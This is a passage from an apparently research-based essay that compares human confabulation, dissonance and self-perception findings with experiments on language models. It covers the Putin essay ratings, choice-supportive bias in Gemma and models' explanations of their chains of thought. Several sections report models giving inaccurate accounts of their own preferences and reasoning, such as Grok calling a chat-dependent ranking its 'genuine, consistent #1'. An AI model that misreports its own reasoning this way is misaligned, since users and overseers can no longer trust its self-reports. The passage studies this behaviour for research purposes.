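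The invented correction is a clear confabulation, but Ou's experiment changed something closer to memory than the card trick did. Johansson's team swapped the photograph and left the participant's memory alone. A person who falsely remembered being asked to write about quarks would also write about quarks, and we wouldn't call her blind to her own choice. Ou acknowledges that the models may have been accurately reporting a corrupted perception of the prompt, but argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because the models overrode a clear statement of the real topic elsewhere in the text.

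Lindsey's models sometimes detected a planted concept, while Ou's did not. Ou suggests this is because Lindsey's models could compare the added concept with an intact prompt, while Ou's change made that comparison impossible. Lindsey's best results also came from much more capable models that Anthropic had trained in its own way, and nobody has yet run Ou's test on models of that kind.

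## Do people and models infer their views from what they have already said?

People who accept a swapped photograph often prefer that face when they choose again, perhaps because they treat the choice they seem to have made as evidence of their own taste. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in 1967 that people often learn what they think by observing what they do. He offered this idea, self-perception theory, as a simpler explanation for experiments that Leon Festinger and his students had explained with cognitive dissonance theory.

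### A dollar for a lie

In the best known of these experiments, which Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith published in 1959, students worked on dull tasks such as turning pegs on a board. According to *On the Mathematics of the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Selinger and Tapp, 2018), the experimenter then pretended that an assistant hadn't turned up, and offered some students $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the work was interesting. The students later rated how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to 5. Those paid $20 gave an average rating of −0.05, close to the −0.45 from students who hadn't lied to anyone. Those paid $1 gave an average of 1.35.

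Festinger's explanation was that people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs, so they try to remove the conflict. A student who lied for $1 has a poorer excuse than one who lied for $20 and can't take the lie back, so he decides that the pegs were fairly interesting.

Bem thought the result could be explained without discomfort. When we hear a man praise a task, we assume he more or less meant it if he was paid $1, but we discount what he says if he was paid $20. According to Bem, the students interpreted their own behaviour in the same way. To test this, he played people a recording that described one of Festinger's participants and asked them to guess his rating of the task. On average, they guessed 0.52 if he had been paid $1, −1.96 if he had been paid $20, and −1.56 if he had told no lie. The guesses were lower than the real ratings but followed a similar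 pattern, even though the listeners hadn't told a lie that could make them uncomfortable.

This shows that an observer's reasoning could produce the result, but not that the students reasoned like observers. Nisbett and Wilson's job applicant study had the same problem, because participants and observers could have agreed for different reasons.

Both theories fit the result of this experiment, but they differ on what the student thought before he lied. Festinger's dissonance theory requires a belief for the lie to conflict with, so the student must have known that he was bored and then changed his mind. Bem's self-perception theory works best if the student had no clear opinion, in which case the lie could have helped to construct one. In the 1972 version of his theory, Bem wrote that people rely on their behaviour to the extent that their internal cues are weak or ambiguous.

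### Looking for the discomfort

Festinger's theory, unlike self-perception theory, predicts that people will feel tense after contradicting themselves, and that they will change their minds less if they can blame the tension on something else. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested this in 1974 by giving students a placebo. They told some students that the pill would make them tense and others that it would have no side effects. The students then wrote an essay against their own views, after the experimenter had stressed that they were free to refuse. Those who could blame the pill hardly changed their attitudes, while those who expected no side effects moved towards what they had written. In 1983, Robert Croyle and Cooper found physical signs of arousal in people who had freely agreed to write such essays.

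But Bem's theory still seemed to explain milder cases. In 1977, Russell Fazio, Zanna and Cooper had students write in favour of a position more extreme than their own. Some students defended a position they still found acceptable, and others defended one they rejected. The researchers also gave some students the chance to blame any tension on the booth they were sitting in. This removed the attitude change among students who had defended a position they rejected. Those who had defended an acceptable position still changed their attitudes, apparently without any discomfort.

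Many psychologists have since used the two theories to explain different things. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, which discusses why people start to behave like their avatars, describes the usual division: self-perception is better suited to people whose attitudes are vague, and dissonance to people whose actions clearly contradict their beliefs.

Both theories predict that writing an essay changes people's views more when they freely chose to write it. Someone who writes an essay because her boss ordered it has an excuse, so she shouldn't feel dissonance, and she can infer little about her own views from what she wrote. A replication led by David Vaidis, published in 2024 with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories, did not confirm this prediction. Some participants wrote an essay against their own views after being told that it was up to them, some wrote one with little choice,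 and some wrote about a neutral subject. Those who argued against their views ended up closer to the position they had defended than those who wrote the neutral essay. But participants who were given a choice did not differ significantly from those who were given little choice.

The people with little choice may still have felt free to refuse, which would have weakened the comparison. But if the result is right, people may change their attitudes simply by thinking of arguments for the other side. The women in the poster experiment also came to like the humorous posters more after writing down reasons, even though they hadn't told a lie that they needed to justify.

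### A choice can look as if it created a preference

Jack Brehm, a student of Festinger's, introduced a different kind of experiment in 1956. People rate several household objects, choose one of two similarly rated objects to take home, and then rate all the objects again. They usually rate the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower. For about fifty years, psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes what people like.

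In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that many of these results could occur even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose a woman rates a toaster and a hairdryer 5 each. Ratings are imprecise, and her true values are 5.4 for the toaster and 4.6 for the hairdryer. When she has to choose, she takes the toaster 80% of the time. On the second rating, each object will on average get its true value, so the chosen object will be ahead by 0.8 when she took the toaster and behind by 0.8 when she took the hairdryer. The average lead is

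0.80 × 0.8 − 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.48.

She has liked the toaster more all along, and her choice revealed that preference. But because she first rated the two objects equally, it looks as if choosing created a preference worth about half a point.

The error comes from picking two objects because their first ratings happened to match. Selinger and Tapp show that it disappears if everyone chooses between the same two objects, whatever ratings they gave. A person's first and second ratings are then two samples of the same opinion, so swapping their order should make no difference on average. In the example, if the woman repeated her first ratings many times, the object she later chooses would be ahead by an average of 0.48 in those ratings too. The average gap would be the same in both ratings, so a researcher would correctly report no effect.

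Chen and Risen instead used a control group that rated the objects twice before choosing, so the choice couldn't have affected either rating. The objects this group later chose also rose from the first rating to the second, almost as much as in the group that chose before the second rating. The difference between the groups was in the direction that dissonance theory predicts, but it supported the theory only weakly.

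Later researchers avoided the problem in several ways and still found an effect. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Hadar Enisman and colleagues estimated it at about 0.4 standard deviations. The swapped photographs avoid the problem too, because if someone later prefers a face she had rejected, her original choice can't have revealed a hidden preference for it. So choosing probably changes people's preferences somewhat, but by less than comparing ratings before and after the choice would suggest.

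### GPT-4o writes about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay about Vladimir Putin and then answer four questions about him, such as how good a leader he was overall and whether he had been good for Russia. Before the questions, they told the model that this was an unrelated task and that it should give its true perceptions, based on its broad knowledge and not on the essay.

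In the first study's 150 runs, the model wrote 50 essays for Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution, an unrelated statistical curve. It rated Putin much more favourably after praising him and much less favourably after criticising him.

The second study had 900 runs and varied the instructions. In half of the runs, the researchers told GPT-4o which essay to write. In the other half, they said it could choose freely, but added that they already had plenty of essays on one side, so the other would be more useful. Psychologists use the same method with people. The table gives the average rating of Putin in each of the six conditions, in standard deviations from the average over the whole study. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between a condition's average rating and that of the neutral essay in the same column, divided by the typical spread of ratings within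 a condition.

| Essay | Told which to write | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 (d = 2.01) | 1.24 (d = 2.75) |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 (d = 1.37) | −1.08 (d = 1.83) |

The shift was larger in both directions when GPT-4o appeared to have a choice. Lehr and colleagues, who describe the increase as sharp, had expected no difference, because a machine presumably has no sense of itself as an agent. They conclude that GPT-4o behaves as if it had something like a human self.

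But about three-quarters of the shift occurred without any choice. After a favourable essay, the rating was 0.95 above the neutral condition when the model had been ordered to write it, and 1.24 above when it had apparently chosen to. For the unfavourable essay, the shifts were 0.81 and 1.09. Lehr and colleagues accept that some of the shift without choice may come from a "context window effect", in which a favourable text makes favourable sentences more likely to follow.

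They also note that these effect sizes are much larger than those in human experiments, but that comparison doesn't mean much. The ratings of 150 people vary with their politics, temperament and experience, while 150 runs of one model differ only through random sampling. Dividing the same change in average rating by a smaller spread gives a larger effect size.

### What the essays can and can't show

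Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that the essay was still in the model's context when it gave its ratings. They repeated the first study in three ways, each time comparing essays the model had written with essays they supplied in the user's message. One version put the whole exchange in a single block of text. GPT-4o's ratings followed the essay in every condition, even when the model had written none of the text.

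A person can also be swayed by someone else's essay, but we wouldn't call that dissonance or self-perception. So the basic effect doesn't require the model to treat the essay as its own. Cummins and colleagues didn't repeat the choice experiment, so their results can't explain why the word "choose" made a difference. Their general reply is that small changes in a prompt often have large and unexpected effects on models, and they see no evidence that this one is different.

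Lehr and colleagues had tried to rule out the possibility that GPT-4o wrote better essays when it appeared to have a choice. They asked another model, Claude 3.5, to rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity, and the effect of choice remained after they controlled for these ratings. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025), they say that new data invalidate the critics' evidence. They also insist that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient.

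If GPT-4o is mimicking people, it may be mimicking what it has read about them. Its training data almost certainly included many descriptions of dissonance experiments, and the phrase "you can freely choose, but the other side would be more useful" comes from them. The model could have learned from these descriptions how participants are supposed to respond. It showed the effect of choice that textbooks describe, whereas Vaidis and his colleagues got a null result from nearly 5,000 people. This is suggestive but hardly conclusive, because GPT-4o could be sensitive to choice for some other reason.

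As in Bem's experiment with the recording, a researcher could describe to a second model what GPT-4o had agreed to write and ask it to guess how GPT-4o then rated Putin. If its guesses also shifted more when GPT-4o had apparently chosen what to write, then what an outside reader can infer would be enough to explain the effect. Using a made-up politician would also help, because the model couldn't then draw on opinions about Putin in its training data.

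### Hiding the model's first answer

The arguments in an essay could persuade anyone who reads it, including its author. In July 2025, Kumaran and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested whether models stick to a choice merely because they have made it. They used bare answers, such as the letter "b", which contain no arguments.

The researchers mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google. They asked it 2,000 questions, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. A second message then invited it to change its answer. In one condition Gemma could see its first answer, and in the other the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". The message also contained advice attributed to another model, which agreed, disagreed or had its answer blanked out. The researchers made up this advice and told Gemma that the adviser was right anywhere from 50% to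 100% of the time.

Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. Most of the difference came from trials in which the adviser disagreed, where the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. When the advice was blank, Gemma never changed a visible answer, and the averages imply that it changed about 12% of hidden ones.

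This design avoids the mistake in the free-choice experiments. Suppose Gemma would pick 25.3 on some question 80% of the time if asked afresh. It picks 25.3, and when shown that answer, it keeps it 95% of the time. We can't tell from the 95% alone whether answering made Gemma more committed, because it was already likely to pick 25.3 again. But when researchers hide the first answer, Gemma keeps 25.3 only 80% of the time, so the other 15 points must come from seeing the answer. Researchers can't hide a first answer from people, because people remember what they chose.

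Seeing an answer also made Gemma more confident in it. The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities that the model gave to "a" and "b", after adjusting them to match how often Gemma was right. When Gemma received no advice, its final confidence was almost exactly right with the answer hidden, but 21 percentage points too high with the answer visible. The visible answer gave Gemma no new information. If Gemma is 70% sure of "b", the software will write "b" in 70% of runs, and the fact that it did so in this run doesn't make "b" more likely to be correct.

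Kumaran and colleagues call this choice-supportive bias and tested several simpler explanations for it. The table shows how often the model changed the first answer in some of their experiments.

| Experiment | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, real cities | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B, invented cities with latitudes listed in the prompt | 17.2% | 33.2% |
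| Gemma 3 12B, told that another model gave the first answer | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| o1-preview, harder questions about real cities | 18.1% | 42.6% |

In the experiment with invented cities, the prompt contained everything the model needed, so the bias doesn't seem to come from a general tendency to rely on text in the prompt over knowledge stored in the weights.

To check whether Gemma was just copying its first answer without looking at the question again, the researchers gave it the much easier task of saying which of two numbers was even. They then replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed this wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed it its real answer, so it must have been reading the question.

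This works like a choice-blindness experiment, except that the question has a right answer. Gemma kept the substituted answer in about a quarter of trials, but these include trials where the adviser backed the wrong answer, so we can't attribute all of them to Gemma sticking with its supposed choice. The task was also easy enough for Gemma to solve immediately. A model might still copy its earlier answer when it is unsure, as Gemma often was about latitudes.

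### Whose answer is it?

The bias vanished when the researchers told Gemma that another model of similar size had given the first answer. We would expect the opposite if Gemma were using the answer sensibly. Another model's answer is new evidence because that model may have learned something Gemma didn't, whereas Gemma's own answer came from the same weights it is about to use again.

The instructions also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, but did not say this about Gemma's own. That statement may have led Gemma to ignore the other model's answer, so it would be useful to repeat the experiment with the same statement in both versions.

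These results seem to conflict with those of Cummins and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o followed an essay regardless of who had written it. But an essay full of praise for Putin can affect a model through its content, whereas Gemma's only reason to give special weight to a bare "b" is that it had picked that answer. Cummins and colleagues also showed only that other people's essays had an effect, so a model's own essay could still affect it more.

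Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for consistency, but they also mention a theory of human confidence that is closer to Bem's. Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw proposed in 2017 that people use their own choices as a clue to how good their evidence was. Someone who has pressed the left button takes this as a sign that she saw something on the left. Gemma may have used "My answer is b" in a similar way, as a clue to how good its evidence for b was. Both explanations predict that the bias will disappear when someone else gave the answer, so this experiment can't distinguish between them.

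The same models also gave up their answers too easily when they met disagreement. Suppose Gemma is 80% sure of "b", and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says "a". By Bayes' rule, "b" is still the better bet, with a probability of

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%.

Gemma should switch only if its initial confidence is below 70%. But when its first answer was hidden, it was more likely than not to switch unless it had been about 96% confident. With blank advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of hidden answers and just 0.7% of visible ones. Visibility made much less difference when the adviser disagreed, with GPT-4o changing 87.9% of hidden answers and 83.8% of visible ones.

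OpenAI's o1-preview, the only model in the table that reasons at length before answering, also showed the bias, though in fewer trials. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* reports a similar bias in tests of 19 models on tasks adapted from human studies. Kumaran and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025. Developers have since changed how they train models to reason, so the exact rates may be out of date.

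### Second-favourite animals

In *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) describes an informal test he ran in December 2025, in which a model's first answer limited what it could say next. He first asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 to name their favourite animal, ten times each in separate chats. They chose the octopus 37 times out of 40, and Gemini chose the dolphin the other three times.

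He started twelve new chats by asking for the model's second-favourite animal, and in eleven the answer was the octopus. When he then asked for the favourite, eight answers were crows, ravens or their relatives, which no model had chosen in the first forty chats.

In ten of the chats, the model now ranked the octopus second and something else first. Schwitzgebel asked whether it would have chosen the octopus if he had asked for its favourite at the start. Every model said no or probably not. He also asked how often it would name the octopus as its favourite. ChatGPT and Grok said 0% or close to it, Claude's estimates ranged from 2% to 25%, and Gemini's were 0% and 30%. Grok explained that the crow was its "genuine, consistent #1".

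The switch to crows is easy to explain without self-perception, because anyone who has just put the octopus second has to put another animal first. The models may never have had a ranking with the octopus first. They may produce the octopus whenever a question asks for an animal they like, and then look for another that fits. The 37 octopus answers are therefore another case where consistency doesn't show that a model has a stored ranking.

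Bem's theory predicts these denials from someone with weak internal cues, who has to rely on what he has said so far. A stranger who read the chat and knew nothing else about Grok would also conclude that it preferred crows and would have said so whenever anyone asked. Similarly, Bem and Keith McConnell found in 1970 that students whose attitudes had shifted after they wrote an essay tended to misremember their earlier attitude as the same as their new one.

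Grok had no earlier attitude to draw on in that chat, though. It had to predict what it would have said in a different chat, and it may have been able to do so only by answering the question again. It could also have been staying consistent with its last answer, since it had just called the crow its favourite and it would have sounded odd to add that it usually picks the octopus. A researcher could separate these explanations by asking the question about the octopus in a new chat with no earlier answers.

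Schwitzgebel considers whether "you" might refer only to the speaker that exists in a particular chat, an idea he takes from Chalmers. If so, a chat that began with second favourites might have created a speaker that really does like crows best. He replies that such a speaker should have said that a different first question would have created a different speaker in its place, one that preferred the octopus, but none did. In a comment below the post, the mathematician John Baez reproduces a chat in which Claude Opus 4.5 also ranked crows above octopuses, but added that it had put the ranking together during the conversation. That sounds more accurate, but a model could have learned to add such caveats without knowing how it reached its ranking.

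The test is small, and the results may depend on the setting. Schwitzgebel mentions that Sean Harrington tried 22 models and found that the octopus made up only 37% of their answers. But ChatGPT and Grok did the same thing with ice cream. They tended to name mint chocolate chip as their favourite or second favourite, depending on which question came first, and then denied that the order had mattered.

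### Commitments inside a chain of thought

A model that reasons at length keeps reading its own earlier words. If it writes "I'm leaning towards yes" in its second sentence, it might treat this remark as Gemma treated its visible answer. A leaning sampled by chance could then become a firm conclusion, even if the model produced no further arguments for it.

A simple calculation shows what effect this would have. Suppose a model writes several sentences, each favouring yes or no, and then gives the answer that most of them favour. The first sentence has a 60% chance of favouring yes. In one case, every later sentence also has a 60% chance, whatever came before. In the other, each sentence makes later sentences for the same side more likely. The second case can be represented by an urn that starts with three "yes" balls and two "no" balls. The model draws a ball, writes a sentence for that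 side, and puts the ball back with another of the same colour.

| Sentences written | Chance of answering yes, independent sentences | Chance of answering yes, each sentence a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 63% |
| 9 | 73% | 66% |
| 101 | 98% | 68% |

When the sentences are independent, longer reasoning brings separate chains to the same answer, as it did for the survey respondent who thought of 101 considerations. But when earlier sentences act as commitments, almost a third of the longest chains still end in "no", because the first few sentences largely decide the rest. A reader of one of these chains would see dozens of sentences in favour of "no" and might mistake them for separate reasons.

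Some of the evidence on real models fits the second column of results better than the first. The probabilities that Smolin and Wilder's models gave depended partly on which chain of reasoning they had just written, and the model that Macar and colleagues tested was swayed mainly by its own sentences. This last result resembles what happened when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that another model had answered. But the probabilities could also differ because the chains contain different arguments, and a model's own sentences may sway it more because they fit the surrounding text better.

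A model can abandon its early answer, as DeepSeek-R1 did on the Python question dozens of steps into its reasoning. The models in the latitude experiments also overreacted to disagreement, so a sentence that begins "But wait" might easily lead a model to drop an earlier leaning. We can't be sure of that, because the objections in those experiments came from an adviser rather than from the model's own reasoning.

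Researchers who look for commitments in chains of thought could also repeat the mistake that Chen and Risen found. Suppose half the questions in a test lead a model to yes 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time. Suppose also that its first sentence and its final answer follow these odds separately, so that neither affects the other. They will still agree in

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

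of cases. The first sentence would seem to commit the model to its answer, when both just reflect the question.

This problem is easier to solve in models than in people. A researcher can run one question many times, so that the openings of the chains of thought differ only by chance. If runs that open by leaning towards yes end in yes more often than the others, the opening text must have caused the difference, but this wouldn't show whether the text worked as a commitment or as an argument. "The car has to be at the car wash" is a reason to drive no matter who writes it, while "I'm leaning towards driving" matters mainly because of who wrote it.

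The latitude experiments come closest to isolating that second kind of sentence, but they tested a final answer from an earlier turn, which the next message pointed out to the model. A passing remark in the middle of a chain is less official and may have less influence. Researchers could test this by having the model continue a chain many times from just after such a remark. They would leave the remark unchanged in some runs, blank it out in others, and in the rest reword it to attribute the leaning towards yes to somebody else. None of these studies did this, so it remains a reasonable guess that models commit themselves as they reason. If they do, blanking out the remark should change some of the final answers even though every argument is still there.

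## Where does the comparison with people fail?

An appendix to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* contains one of the most detailed comparisons between chains of thought and human explanations. It likens reasoning text to the sincere but mistaken explanations that Nisbett and Wilson described, and to a split-brain patient's explanation of why one hand had pointed to a shovel, which Gazzaniga attributed to an "interpreter" in the brain. Brains and language models both do many calculations in parallel, and both may then produce a step-by-step story that leaves most of them out. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it had added 36 and 59 was such a story.

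The appendix calls the human and machine cases "conceptually similar", but it says that models do not think as people do and that the comparison with the interpreter is speculative. Surgery had cut off the patient's speaking hemisphere from the cause of the action, whereas a language model can draw on its activations from earlier text when it explains itself. Nisbett and Wilson's participants are a better match because they had intact brains and still gave wrong reasons.

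People can easily read too much into these similarities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a human-like mind in text because the text resembles what human thought produces. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare current research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They think the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory.

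*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, dismissing an ability because it doesn't take a recognisably human form, which the primatologist Frans de Waal called anthropodenial. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give the example of a model that has learned a general method of addition. It can add even if people use a different method, whereas a model that only looked up memorised sums could not. A difference in mechanism therefore doesn't by itself invalidate the comparison. But Millière and Rathkopf also warn that psychologists' methods rely on assumptions about people that may not hold for models.

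Researchers can also use psychological terms without assuming a human-like mind. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) calls an explanation "grounded" if the cause it gives matches measurements. When models tuned compilers, the programs that turn code into machine instructions, their changes worked 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were grounded. When they tuned the settings of a machine-learning system, their explanations were grounded 30 points more often than their changes worked. These explanations were about software, not the models' own reasons, so they aren't confabulations about the self. But the same approach would work for a model's account of its own answer if researchers could measure what caused that answer.

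### Reasons that come before the answer

Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers explained their choice of stockings after making it. A chain of thought comes before the final answer, and the model uses it as input for that answer, as *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes. Even *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), one of the sharpest critiques of treating this text as thought, separates it from explanations given afterwards and cites Nisbett and Wilson only for the latter. So the stockings experiment is not evidence that a chain of thought had no effect on the answer.

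Written working may be a closer human counterpart to a model's chain of thought. Millière and Rathkopf note that a student may fail to solve a maths problem in her head but solve it with pen and paper. Removing a model's chain of thought removes both its written notes and some of its computation, and experiments can separate the two. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* cites work by Pfau and colleagues in which models solved problems they had previously failed once they could write meaningless filler, such as dots, before answering, particularly if they had received suitable training.

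Some experimental models can do extra computation without writing anything. Millière and Rathkopf describe one, built by Geiping and colleagues, that can repeat an internal calculation as many times as the experimenter chooses. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps "but had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it switched to "glow sticks". Its answer changed without the model writing any text that could have reported or justified it.

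A researcher could ask an ordinary model the same question with no reasoning, with filler and with a chain of thought. If filler worked as well as the chain of thought, the extra computation would have produced the answer, and the content of the chain would have been unnecessary. The researcher could also ask the model to answer directly and then explain its answer, as the shoppers did, and test whether that explanation was less faithful than reasoning written beforehand.

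The comparison may still hold in some cases, because the order of the text isn't necessarily the order of the decision. The probes that Cox and Boppana used suggest that models sometimes settle on an answer before they write. But researchers have to establish that the answer was already settled, because they can't infer it from the order of the text.

### A transcript in place of a memory

Most of the models Wu tested nearly always rejected false claims about their choices. They may have done so simply by rereading the conversation, so this result doesn't show that models know themselves better than people do. Šekrst and Geld (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that Johansson's team could expose mistaken reports only because it had an independent record of each choice. A model in a chat also has such a record, since the conversation includes its earlier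 answer.

To test this, a researcher could ask a second model to check the user's claims against the transcript. If the second model caught as many false claims as the first, the first model's success would not be evidence of self-knowledge by the standard Nisbett and Wilson applied to people.

A researcher could edit a model's transcript so that it records the wrong choice. Software would normally recompute the model's activations from the edited text, so no trace of the original choice would remain. If the model objected, it would be judging the options again or noticing that the recorded choice didn't fit the rest of the text. A person who notices a swapped photograph may instead remember the original. A model could do this only if the researcher preserved some of its earlier activations.

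This contrast is less sharp than it looks, because people also consult receipts and diaries, and their reports about a choice may not come from memory alone. Šekrst and Geld cite a 2021 brain–computer interface study of choice blindness by Rebouillat and colleagues. Participants' reports reflected both internal evidence about their decision and the feedback they received, and misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak. The model that Asvin G. and Lindsey studied also seemed to compare its text with a stored plan. Although people and models store internal evidence differently, researchers could vary its strength and the outside feedback separately in both.

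### Asking for the first time, a thousand times

A researcher can get a person's first answer to a question only once. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, for example, had chosen between the bets an hour before they priced them. A model without a memory feature starts each chat with no trace of the last one, so a researcher can ask it the same question afresh thousands of times.

Percentages from experiments on people and on a single model therefore describe different things. Suppose 70% of the people in a study choose a painting over a cartoon. It might be that 70% of them would always choose the painting and the rest never would, or that each person would choose it 70% of the time. If everyone could answer twice without remembering the first answer, people in the first case would always give the same answer, while those in the second would do so 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. We can't tell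 these cases apart by asking each person once, so the group's 70% doesn't give us the odds for any individual. If one model chooses the painting in 70% of new chats, that figure does describe the odds for a single system, because a thousand chats with one model are a thousand answers from the same participant.

Repeated questions would be especially useful for studying preference reversals. O'Donoghue and colleagues had to make assumptions about how noisily people express their preferences, because nobody can ask the same person often enough to measure it. But a researcher could have a model choose between two bets in one set of chats and price each bet in others, so that no answer could influence another. Suppose the model chose the near-certain bet in 80% of chats but put a higher price on it in only 20% of comparisons. That would violate even O'Donoghue and colleagues' weakest version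 of a stable preference, which requires the model to favour the same bet more than half the time by both methods.

A supporter of the comparison can accept all this, because people also vary from one moment to the next. Mazeika and colleagues even described models' choices with a formula that came from research on people. Researchers can measure this variation in a model by repeating a question, but in a person they have to estimate it. Repetition therefore makes the human findings easier to test on models, even if it makes the percentages harder to compare.

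### Changing the cause directly

Smith and Miller objected that an experiment comparing two groups can't show why one shopper made her choice. With a language model, researchers can rerun the same case and change only one part of the model's internal state. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Internal features that represented Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento".

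If the model had explained its answer by saying that Dallas is in Texas, this experiment would have supported its explanation in that case. So a model's explanations aren't necessarily as hard to check as people's. A researcher could find the internal state that corresponds to the reason a model gives, then see whether changing that state changes the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* points out that models often have several routes to the same answer, and that one route can take over when researchers block another. So a model may have been using the blocked route even if its answer stays the same. Tracing individual routes also takes so much work that it is hard to do in the largest models.

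An answer that changes can be just as hard to interpret. A natural language autoencoder turns a model's activations into an English description and then tries to rebuild the activations from it. In one experiment, researchers edited such a description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, made the matching change to the model's activations, and found that its choices changed. Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state affected the choice, but argue that the state could have been a belief, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain outputs.

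They also doubt that the tool's descriptions are accurate. Suppose the tool describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the part about "sorry" is enough to rebuild the activations, the tool gets a perfect score even if the claim about the decision is false. The tool can therefore confabulate about the model, as the model can about itself.

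Brain researchers can also intervene, and they face the same problem of deciding what an internal state represents, so a defender of the comparison might call the difference one of degree. But nobody can rerun a shopper's morning with one thought replaced, as researchers can with a model's reasoning. This makes it possible to settle some questions about models that have stayed open about people since 1977.

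### Discomfort, imitation or reward

Festinger's dissonance theory uses discomfort to explain why people change their attitudes, and later versions gave a larger role to self-image. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) applies the theory to models by giving them contradictory prompts and looking for hedging, excessive justification and sudden changes of position. A model could do all of these without feeling any discomfort. The shift that Lehr and colleagues found in GPT-4o's ratings of Putin therefore isn't evidence that the model felt discomfort or had a self-image to protect.

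The model might have learned the pattern from ordinary human writing or from psychology papers, or its training might have rewarded consistency or agreement with the user. Zanna and Cooper used a placebo pill to test for discomfort in people. An imaginary pill wouldn't be a reliable test for a model, because a model trained on descriptions of their experiment could respond as their participants did.

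Models contain a lot of knowledge about psychological tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four common questionnaires about personality, values and morality. The models were nearly perfect at identifying which trait a question measures. When GPT-5 had to answer in a way that would produce a particular score, it missed by an average of 0.1 points on a five-point scale, compared with about 1.7 for random answers.

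The evidence that models can produce whatever score they are asked for is stronger than the evidence that most of them remember the questionnaires' wording. A model could produce a requested score without having memorised the questionnaire, because anyone who reads "I see myself as someone who is reserved" can guess that it measures extraversion and see which answer would give a low score. When the models tried to write out questions from the questionnaire's name and the question number, their versions were on average no closer to the originals than a short definition of the trait was (0.31 and 0.32 on a scale of similarity). GPT-5 did better, at 0.56, and filled in the missing key word in 79% of questions.

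Researchers found clearer signs that models recognize the Thematic Apperception Test, in which people make up stories about ambiguous pictures. *GenPT* (2026) asked models that can read images to name the test and even the card number, and reports strong evidence that their training data included the material.

Researchers can look for memorised responses by rewording a problem while keeping its structure. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) did this with the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley would save several people but kill one. Aya-23 35B judged this permissible only 2.8% of the time in the classic wording, but favoured it 100% of the time in an equivalent version set in the skies. The figures for GPT-4o mini were 98.8% and 100%. Aya's answer depended on the wording, but we can't tell whether it had memorised a response to the classic version or misread the new one. GPT-4o mini's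 consistency doesn't rule out memorisation either, because a capable model might recognise the reworded problem.

Famous findings that later failed to replicate could better test whether a model copies the psychological literature or responds through some process similar to a person's, because only a model that copies should reproduce them. Researchers could also compare a base model with the assistant built from it. If a dissonance-like pattern appeared only in the assistant, it would be more likely to come from the later training than from the text the base model learned from.

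A pattern learned by imitation isn't necessarily superficial. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people also explain themselves with theories picked up from their culture, and a woman who learned from her parents to stand by what she has said still stands by it. Bem's theory doesn't involve discomfort, so a model that treated its own words as evidence would fit it however it had learned to do so. The objection therefore counts much more against applying dissonance theory to models than against applying self-perception theory. Imitation still matters in practice, because a copied pattern may disappear in situations that the training text never covered.

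### Who is taking the test?

Psychologists trust a questionnaire partly because its scores predict what people do. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, checked whether scores also predict what 17 language models do. They gave the models established tests of sexism, racism and morality, then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and give advice on moral dilemmas.

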